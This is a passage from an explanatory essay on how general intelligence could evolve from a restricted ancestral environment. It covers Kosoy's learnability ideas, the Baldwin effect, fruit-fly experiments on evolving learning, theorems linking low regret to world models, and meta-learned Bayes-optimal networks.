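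It also needs a world in which experience at home is informative about other places. The commenter suggested assuming that physical laws are the same throughout space and time, which would help thinking to generalise. Kosoy suggested a mathematical version based on *analytic functions*, which are extremely smooth functions such as polynomials, sines and exponentials. If we know an analytic function exactly on any small interval, we can work out its values everywhere else. We can't do this for a function defined by an arbitrary program, because the program may contain an instruction such as "if x is greater than 1,000, return 0", which we could not discover by studying values below 1,000. Kosoy thought the idea would be fairly easy to formalise for environments with continuous states, although finding the best policy in them is generally infeasible.

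Real observations are never exact, and small errors can grow very large when we extrapolate. For example, 1/(1 − x) and 1 + x + x² differ by about 0.001 at x = 0.1, but at x = 0.9 the first is 10 and the second is 2.71. So even in an analytic world, knowledge gained in a restricted environment is reliable only for a limited distance outside it.

Another helpful feature of our world, Kosoy notes in her post, is that processes at different scales can largely be understood separately. People learned how stones and planets move without knowing what matter is made of. She argued that we would never have reached our current understanding of physics if every step had required a theory of the smallest particles.

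These features suggest that a prior can give weight to parts of environments, such as the way objects fall, rather than treating the savannah and the moon as two separate environments. The moon then gets weight from the parts it shares with Earth. Gravity on the moon's surface is about a sixth as strong as on Earth, but it follows the same law. Human intuition seems to handle such cases more easily than others. Most people find relativity and quantum mechanics strange, as one would expect if our inborn priors gave such environments very little weight. Physicists still learned them, so if people do have something like a prior, that weight was not zero.

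In the commenter's account, learnability would also make evolution's success depend less on luck. If our world belongs to a learnable countable class, every prior that gives weight to each member eventually works for a patient enough agent, so evolution does not have to find one particular prior. Human patience limits the range of priors that work. Someone who makes one decision per second, 16 hours a day, for 50 years makes about a billion decisions, or 2³⁰. In the earlier example of the safe arm and the unknown arm, the agent's horizon had to exceed the odds against the unknown arm before trying it was worthwhile. By that rough standard, a prior could make the truth up to about 30 bits too improbable and still work. If the class contains traps, this tolerance disappears, and much more depends on which prior evolution happened to select.

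Kosoy's frequentist property could therefore answer part of the question the commenter left open. If our universe belongs to a suitable learnable class, the property would explain why many simple priors do well in it. But the same question then applies to the class, since no theorem shows that our universe belongs to one that is both learnable and simple.

### How restricted was the ancestral environment?

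Kosoy's question assumes that general intelligence developed in "a rather restricted environment". Much of the difficulty disappears if our ancestors' environment was more varied, because selection would then have depended on how well they handled a wider range of problems. Their climate changed, they competed with other people, and they had a growing culture to learn.

A simple calculation shows how often conditions would have to change for curiosity to spread. Suppose curiosity reduces an animal's offspring by 1 percent in every generation, because curious animals eat bad food and wander into danger. Occasionally a drought forces the population to find new food, and in that generation the curious animals have twice as many offspring as the others. Over 1,000 generations, the ratio of curious animals to others grows by a factor of about 45 if droughts come every 50 generations, but shrinks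 by a factor of about 23 if they come every 100. The ratio stays level if a drought comes about every 69 generations, or every 1,700 years for a species with 25-year generations.

Human ancestors lived through repeated ice ages and, in Africa, many shifts between wet and dry conditions. According to the *variability selection* hypothesis, such instability favoured flexible animals over those adapted to any one habitat. The speed of change matters as much as its size. One of the main climate cycles, which follows a slow wobble in the Earth's axis, takes roughly 20,000 years, or 800 human generations. At that pace, inborn behaviour would have time to adapt to each new phase, and with the invented figures above, the incurious would win easily. Droughts and other changes over decades or centuries would favour learning more. Climate cannot be the whole explanation, since many other African animals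 lived through the same changes without developing anything like human intelligence.

Other people may have been a more demanding part of the environment than the weather. According to the *social intelligence* hypothesis, primates became intelligent mainly by cooperating and competing with one another. Rivals, unlike droughts, respond to an animal's plans. In a guessing game like Hibbard's, an opponent who has worked out a player's fixed pattern can win every time. A specialist that is perfect against today's rivals may therefore do badly against later generations, so the specialist with no regret in the table above may not exist for long. Each improvement in one person's reasoning also makes the problem harder for everyone else, even if they all stay in the same valley.

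However, rivalry alone does not guarantee that learning is useful. In the guessing game, a player who tosses a fair coin each round wins half the rounds on average against any opponent, without learning anything. Learning gives an advantage only against opponents whose play has a pattern to exploit. It is also unclear why skill at predicting rivals should help anyone understand planets. Under View B it would not, so a defender of the social hypothesis still needs View A, the third view or something similar to explain how that skill extends to physics.

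Culture also makes human environments vary. People today speak about 7,000 languages, and a healthy baby can learn any of them as a first language. An inborn vocabulary would be useless to a child who grew up among speakers of another language, even in a similar climate. Tools, customs and stories also differ between groups and accumulate over time, so each generation partly creates the environment the next one has to learn in. Even a population that never moved would face new problems as its inventions spread.

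Culture also changes what we can infer from the moon landing. Thousands of people worked out together how to reach the moon, using mathematics and engineering that others had developed over centuries. Modern humans had existed for around 300,000 years by then, and for nearly all of that time they had no writing. If their brains contained a general algorithm throughout, it was not enough by itself to get them to the moon.

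The commenter also objected to Kosoy's comparison of human history to a series of trials, each lasting one lifetime. If evolution or history were ordinary reinforcement learning of this kind, the commenter argued, people would be born with the knowledge gained in earlier trials and would not need history. In the commenter's view, history consists of summarising data, building models and communicating across time. Kosoy replied that this took the comparison too literally, and that people are not born with the knowledge but acquire it in a way that is much easier than rediscovering it.

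Kosoy replies that an individual needs less general ability than the moon landing suggests. It may be enough to learn quickly from others and occasionally add something useful. These abilities would have been useful in the ancestral environment, where children had to learn which plants to eat and how to make tools. Kosoy's reply therefore makes their evolution easier to explain, and it attributes some of the generality to culture rather than to the brain.

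A more varied ancestral environment would support both accounts of how general intelligence evolved, because it would put specialists at a disadvantage and let selection adjust the prior over more kinds of situation. But it would also weaken Kosoy's evidence for View A. Her argument depends on the gap between the problems our ancestors faced and the problems people later solved. If our ancestors already faced a great variety of problems, even a collection of separate tricks would cover many of the later ones. Some of the gap remains on any account, because our ancestors never had to steer in a vacuum. The size of that remaining gap depends on whether spaceflight required new abilities or the use of old ones, such as planning, measuring and teaching, in an unfamiliar place.

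## What selection for good performance produces

A program that is useless until its last bit is in place can hardly evolve by small improvements. In *How Learning Can Guide Evolution*, Hinton and Nowlan (1987) simulated this problem and found that learning can make it much easier to solve. Each simulated animal has a neural network with 20 possible connections, which can be present or absent. The animal gains an advantage only if all 20 are set correctly, so getting 19 right helps no more than getting none right. Only one of the roughly one million (2²⁰) possible networks gives the advantage.

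One gene controls each connection. It can make the connection, leave it out, or install a switch that the animal sets during its life. The animals learn by trying random combinations of switch settings until they find the right network. They do not pass these settings on to their offspring.

Suppose an animal has time for 1,000 guesses. If ten of its genes are correct and the other ten install switches, each guess has a 1 in 1,024 chance of being right, and the animal has about a 62 percent chance of finding the right network. With 15 switches the chance falls to 3 percent, and with five the animal needs about 32 guesses on average. Every additional correct gene helps, so selection can collect the correct genes gradually. *Cooperation as well as learning* (2024), a commentary on the simulation, explains that learning gives value to a partial set of genes that would otherwise be useless. Biologists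 call this the *Baldwin effect*, after James Mark Baldwin, who proposed it in 1896.

Hinton and Nowlan's population found the right network after producing far fewer than 2²⁰ animals when the animals could learn, but never found it when they couldn't. Even if a non-learning animal had been born with the right genes, mating would probably have broken up the combination, leaving fewer than one equally good offspring on average. Among animals that could learn, though, selection only weakly favored replacing the last few switches with fixed connections, because an animal could set them correctly after a few guesses.

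Hinton and Nowlan acknowledge that their problem is extreme. If natural selection usually has a gradual path to follow, the Baldwin effect matters much less. They also assume that the animals can already learn and recognise success, so the effect cannot explain where the first ability to learn came from. The animals live in one unchanging environment and learn only the 20 settings it requires. The simulation thus gives a reason for learning to spread in a very restricted environment, but this learning mostly serves to build an instinct.

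### Breeding fruit flies that learn

Mery and Kawecki (2002), in *Experimental evolution of learning ability in fruit flies*, kept flies for 51 generations under conditions meant to favour learning. *Experimental Evolutionary Biology of Learning in Drosophila melanogaster* (Mery, 2003) describes the design. In each generation, 150 flies from each of eight selected lines and eight control lines could lay eggs on an orange jelly or a pineapple jelly during three periods of three hours. For the selected lines, one jelly contained bitter quinine during the first period. In the third period neither jelly was bitter, and the researchers bred the next generation of these lines only from eggs laid in that period on the jelly that had never contained quinine. The bitter fruit alternated between generations, so an inborn preference for one fruit that helped a fly would harm its offspring.

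At first, the flies' early experience of quinine had no detectable effect on where they laid eggs later. From about generation 15, the selected flies consistently avoided the fruit that had been bitter. By generation 47, they changed their preference after 45 minutes of exposure to quinine, while the control flies needed 135 minutes for one fruit and 225 for the other. After 315 minutes, the two groups did equally well, so selection had made the flies learn faster without raising the limit of what they could learn in this task. The selected flies also remembered for longer: they still avoided the bitter fruit three hours after training, whereas the control flies showed no detectable memory after two.

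Mery estimates that by generation 23 better learning gave the selected flies a 15 percent advantage in *geometric mean fitness*, which multiplies the results of successive generations instead of adding them. This measure is relevant to whether selection requires good performance everywhere or only on average. Suppose a fly and its descendants have a strong inborn preference and lay 90 percent of their eggs on orange. If the right fruit changes every generation, the share of eggs on it alternates between 0.9 and 0.1. The ordinary average is 0.5, the same as for a fly with no preference, but the geometric mean is √(0.9 × 0.1), or 0.3. A learner that lays 0.6 of its eggs on the right fruit in every generation has a geometric mean of 0.6.

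A line of descent that fails completely in one generation dies out, however well it did before. So when a change affects the whole population at once, selection weights failure much more heavily than an ordinary average would. In this respect it resembles a guarantee for each environment, but it still weights environments by how often they occur, so one that never occurs has no influence. If half the flies had faced each bitter fruit in the same generation, the ordinary average would have been the better measure.

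The improvement carried over to new tasks. When Mery and Kawecki offered the flies apple and tomato jelly in generation 43, the selected flies learned which one to avoid and the control flies showed no response. Kawecki's *Evolutionary Ecology of Learning* describes a more demanding test, in which researchers exposed flies to an odour while a machine shook them violently, then let them choose between that odour and another. The selected flies again did substantially better, although the task involved a different behaviour and a different kind of unpleasant experience. Their memory after 24 hours had also improved, even though the original task required them to remember for only a few hours.

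Selection on one narrow task produced a broader ability than the task required. Kawecki concludes that evolution acted on a fairly general ability to learn from unpleasant experiences. But all of these tests involve connecting a taste or smell with something unpleasant, so going from one test to another is a much smaller step than going from gathering berries to designing rockets.

The selected flies' learning ability also had disadvantages when there was nothing to learn. Selected females lived 15 percent shorter lives than control females, and selected males 10 percent shorter lives than control males. The selected larvae also competed less well for scarce food. When each group competed against a standard strain, control flies made up about 80 percent of the survivors and selected flies about 55 percent. The general learner in the earlier table lost value in its home environment because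 it had to find things out, but these larvae were at a disadvantage before they had used their learning ability.

### Which changes favour learning

Alternating the bitter fruit made experience useful, but not all environmental change does. For *Components of change in the evolution of learning and unlearned preference*, Dunlap and Stephens (2009) ran a selection experiment on flies for 30 generations. They separately varied how often the same action was best from one generation to the next and how reliably a fly's own experience indicated the best action. Whether learning evolved depended on the combination of the two.

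Suppose a fly that always chooses orange picks the right fruit in a fraction f of cases, and a fly that always follows its experience picks the right fruit in a fraction r of cases. If f is 0.5 and r is 0.8, the learner does better. If f is 0.9 and r is still 0.8, the instinctive fly does better, even though the environment still changes sometimes. If conditions change so quickly within a fly's life that r falls to 0.5, learning is no better than a coin toss.

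Learning therefore does best when the right action varies between generations but stays the same long enough for an individual to use what it has learned. Dunlap, Austin and Figueiredo (2019), in *Components of change and the evolution of learning in theory and experiment*, describe a consensus among theorists that the predictability and timescale of change are crucial. They add that the definition of change differs between models, and that comparisons between living species require assumptions about a past nobody can observe.

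Selection can also make learning narrower. In *Experimental evolution of prepared learning*, Dunlap and Stephens (2014) varied the reliability of different kinds of cue. After 40 generations, the flies had become better at learning reliable associations and worse at learning unreliable ones. In terms of priors, selection had moved weight towards some connections between events and away from others. Nothing in Mery and Kawecki's experiment made other kinds of learning misleading, so their flies could become better at several tasks at once without penalty.

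A constant environment can favour learning too. In *The effect of learning on experimental evolution of resource preference*, Mery and Kawecki (2004) made the same fruit correct in every generation and gave some lines a chance to learn which it was. They report that learning ability still evolved, even though it has costs and an inborn preference would have been enough. The chance to learn slowed the evolution of an inborn preference when orange was the correct fruit and sped it up when pineapple was.

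Kawecki hypothesizes that learning has the largest effect on flies without a strong preference. The original flies already laid about 57 percent of their eggs on orange. When orange was correct, learning would therefore have helped flies with a weak preference for it catch up with the others, making inborn differences matter less. When pineapple was correct, flies with a strong preference for orange would rarely have tried pineapple and would have learned little, while less biased flies could benefit. Learning would then have made inborn differences matter more, as it did in Hinton and Nowlan's simulation.

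Selection for a test score does not always improve learning, because other abilities can affect the score. Hamlin, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *Directional selection failed to produce changes in olfactory Y-maze learning and memory*, trained flies to connect an odour with sugar. For ten generations, they bred only from flies that climbed out of the starting chamber of a maze and chose that odour, both soon after training and four hours later. The flies' climbing changed, but the proportion of correct choices in the learning test was 0.522 in generation 4 and 0.521 in generation 10, little better than chance.

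Hamlin and colleagues estimated how much of the variation between flies was genetic, using lines that had contributed to the starting population. The estimate was 61 percent for climbing in the learning test but only about 7 percent for learning, so selection had much more inherited variation to act on in climbing. Ten generations can still be enough to improve learning. In a similar experiment described in *Regulatory and sequence evolution in response to selection for improved associative learning*, parasitic wasps had to connect a colour with a place to lay eggs, and learning improved in all four selected lines within that time. What selection produces depends on the inherited variation available as well as on the task.

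### From low regret to a model of the world

In *Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024), Richens and Everitt study agents that perform well even when the process generating their observations changes. They prove that if an agent's policies meet a regret bound after each of a large set of such changes, the agent must have learned an approximate *causal model* of the process. Such a model describes which things influence which others, as well as which tend to occur together. For an optimal agent, the model is exact.

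Someone can decide whether to take an umbrella by looking at a barometer, without knowing whether the barometer causes rain. But if a child sets the needle by hand, trusting it leads to bad decisions. An agent that keeps its regret low in both cases must treat the barometer as a sign of the weather, not a cause of it. Earlier results had already shown the converse, that an agent with a good causal model can find low-regret policies after such changes.

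*General agents contain world models* (Richens et al., 2025) proves a related result for Markov decision processes, where the agent always sees the current state. The agent receives a goal, such as bringing the environment into a certain state, and chooses its actions accordingly. If the agent meets a regret bound for a large set of simple goals, an algorithm can extract a model of the environment from its policy. Better performance or more complex goals require a more accurate model.

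Both results set a limit on the worst regret. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) instead limits average regret and also allows agents to choose at random. Regret here means the share of the best attainable probability of success that the agent loses. The environment must have finitely many states, which the agent observes exactly. The probabilities of moving between states must not change over time, and the agent must be able to reach every state from every other, so the theorem does not cover environments with permanent traps.

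The proof uses bets to measure what the agent knows about its environment. Suppose pressing a button in a certain state opens a door with probability P. The agent must first bet on whether the door will open more than k times or at most k times, then press the button in that state n times. It meets the goal if it wins the bet. For n = 100 and P = 0.3, "more than k" is the better bet for k from 0 to 29, and "at most k" is better from 30 onwards. An observer who asks the agent to bet at every k can estimate P from the k at which the agent switches. Nayebi's formula gives (30 − ½)/100, or 0.295.

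An agent with some regret might sometimes choose the worse bet. If the better bet wins with probability 0.8, choosing the worse one with probability w reduces the agent's chance of success from 0.8 to 0.8 − 0.6w, so its regret is 0.75w. If its regret is at most 0.03, it chooses the worse bet at most 4 percent of the time. When the better bet wins with probability 0.51, the same regret allows the agent to choose the worse bet about three quarters of the time. But such close bets occur only near the switching point, and they make up a smaller share of the bets as n increases.

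If the agent's average regret over all these bets is at most δ, then the average error in the estimated probabilities is at most

t/√n + δ/c + a term of order 1/n

where c = 4m/(1 + 2m) and t = √((1 + 2m)/(1 − 2m)). The margin m can be any number between 0 and ½, and it determines which bets count as close. With m = 0.3, c is 0.75 and t is 2. For n = 10,000 and δ = 0.03, the first two terms give 0.02 + 0.04 = 0.06. For n = 100 they give 0.24. For n = 1 the bound exceeds 1 and says nothing, so an agent that pursues only very short goals may not need an accurate model.

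Increasing n does not remove the term δ/c. An agent with an average regret of 0.03 could fail completely on 3 percent of the transitions if it bets perfectly on all the others, and the extracted model could then be entirely wrong about that 3 percent. Average performance had the same weakness in the earlier comparison with frequentist guarantees. A limit on the regret for every goal would rule out such a failure, but it requires far more of the agent. Nayebi notes that the 2025 proof by Richens and colleagues needs a number of goals proportional to the product of the number of actions, the square of the number of states, and n. With 10 actions, 100 states and n = 100, that is on the order of ten million goals.

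Nayebi also proves that agents need memory when they cannot see the whole state. Suppose two histories end with the same observation but call for different bets, and the best bet after each wins with probability 0.8. An agent whose memory does not distinguish the histories must bet the same way after both, so its average regret on them is at least 0.375. If such pairs make up 10 percent of the evaluation, its overall regret is at least 0.0375. An agent with lower regret must remember something that distinguishes the histories in at least some of these pairs.

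In this more general setting, yes-or-no bets show which outcome the agent considers more likely, but not how likely. An observer can estimate that probability by offering the agent a choice between betting on the outcome and entering a lottery with known odds. With K lotteries at evenly spaced odds, the average squared error of the estimated probabilities is at most 2δ + 1/(4K²), where δ is now the average regret over these choices. For ten lotteries and a regret of 0.01, the bound is 0.0225, which corresponds to a typical error of about 0.15.

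None of these theorems implies that selection on a narrow set of tasks will produce a general agent. They assume an agent that already performs well on a wide set of goals or after many changes, and derive what it must know. All three results are compatible with the specialist in the earlier evolutionary example, which had no regret in its ancestral environment and did badly elsewhere. Nayebi states that no theorem of this kind can show that an agent must distinguish situations that its goals never test. He also has to exclude evaluations in which the same answer is nearly always right, because an agent that always gave that answer would pass without knowing anything.

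The theorems can still explain part of what happened on the moon. If survival had required our ancestors to pursue many different goals in the physical world, they would have needed to know what actions do there to succeed at all of them. Someone with that knowledge can use it to pursue new goals, as long as the same facts still hold. But this explanation depends on how varied the ancestral goals were.

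The theorems also don't show whether an agent uses a simple general algorithm or a large collection of tricks, because they concern the information in its behaviour, whatever produces it. Nayebi proves that two agents whose regret goes to zero on the same tasks must have equivalent memories, if neither remembers any distinctions the tasks do not require. Those agents could still use quite different algorithms to form their memories and act on them.

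### Networks trained across many tasks

Computer scientists can directly test what selection for average performance produces. In *memory-based meta-learning*, a neural network with memory is trained to improve its average performance on tasks drawn from a chosen distribution. After training, the network learns each new task using only its memory. The training distribution plays the same role as the prior in a Bayesian average.

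In *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* (2020), Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues tested meta-trained networks on prediction problems and bandits. Earlier theoretical work had argued that this type of training rewards Bayes-optimal behaviour. The trained networks behaved much like Bayes-optimal agents and computed their answers in similar ways. Each could approximately simulate the other, so a state of the network's memory corresponded roughly to a state of the Bayesian agent's beliefs. Mikulik and colleagues also showed that a Bayes-optimal agent is a fixed point of training, meaning that further training does not change it.

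Mikulik and colleagues suggest that meta-learning could approximate Bayes-optimal agents even for tasks where nobody has a tractable model. In practice, this would avoid some of the difficulty of computing a Bayes-optimal policy, though their evidence comes from small problems. Success on several bandit and prediction tasks cannot settle Kosoy's conjecture, which was about whether feasible algorithms can approach Bayes-optimality for whole classes of environments.

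Outside the training distribution, a Bayes-optimal network can fail in the same way as any agent whose hypotheses leave out the true environment. Suppose that in training one arm of a bandit always pays 0.7, and the other pays 1 with some probability between 0.4 and 0.6, and nothing otherwise. If the second arm later pays with probability 0.9, the network never pulls it. Even if someone forced it to try that arm, its estimate of the probability would never exceed 0.6.

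A real network might not behave like this. After seeing 90 payouts in 100 pulls, one network might estimate 0.9 and another 0.6. The chance of such a result in training is less than one in a billion, so the two networks would have practically the same average score. Which one training produces therefore depends on the network's design and the details of the training process. Similarly, natural selection doesn't favor either of two animals that behave identically in the ancestral environment.

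A Bayes-optimal agent treats an unfamiliar situation as if it knew the right probabilities for its uncertainty. People often behave differently when they notice that they lack knowledge, such as by avoiding bets on the color of a ball drawn from an urn with unknown proportions. Good average performance does not require this caution, so *Beyond Bayes-optimality* (2022) modified meta-training to produce agents that are sensitive to risk and to this kind of ignorance. The agents showed both effects in standard decision-making experiments.
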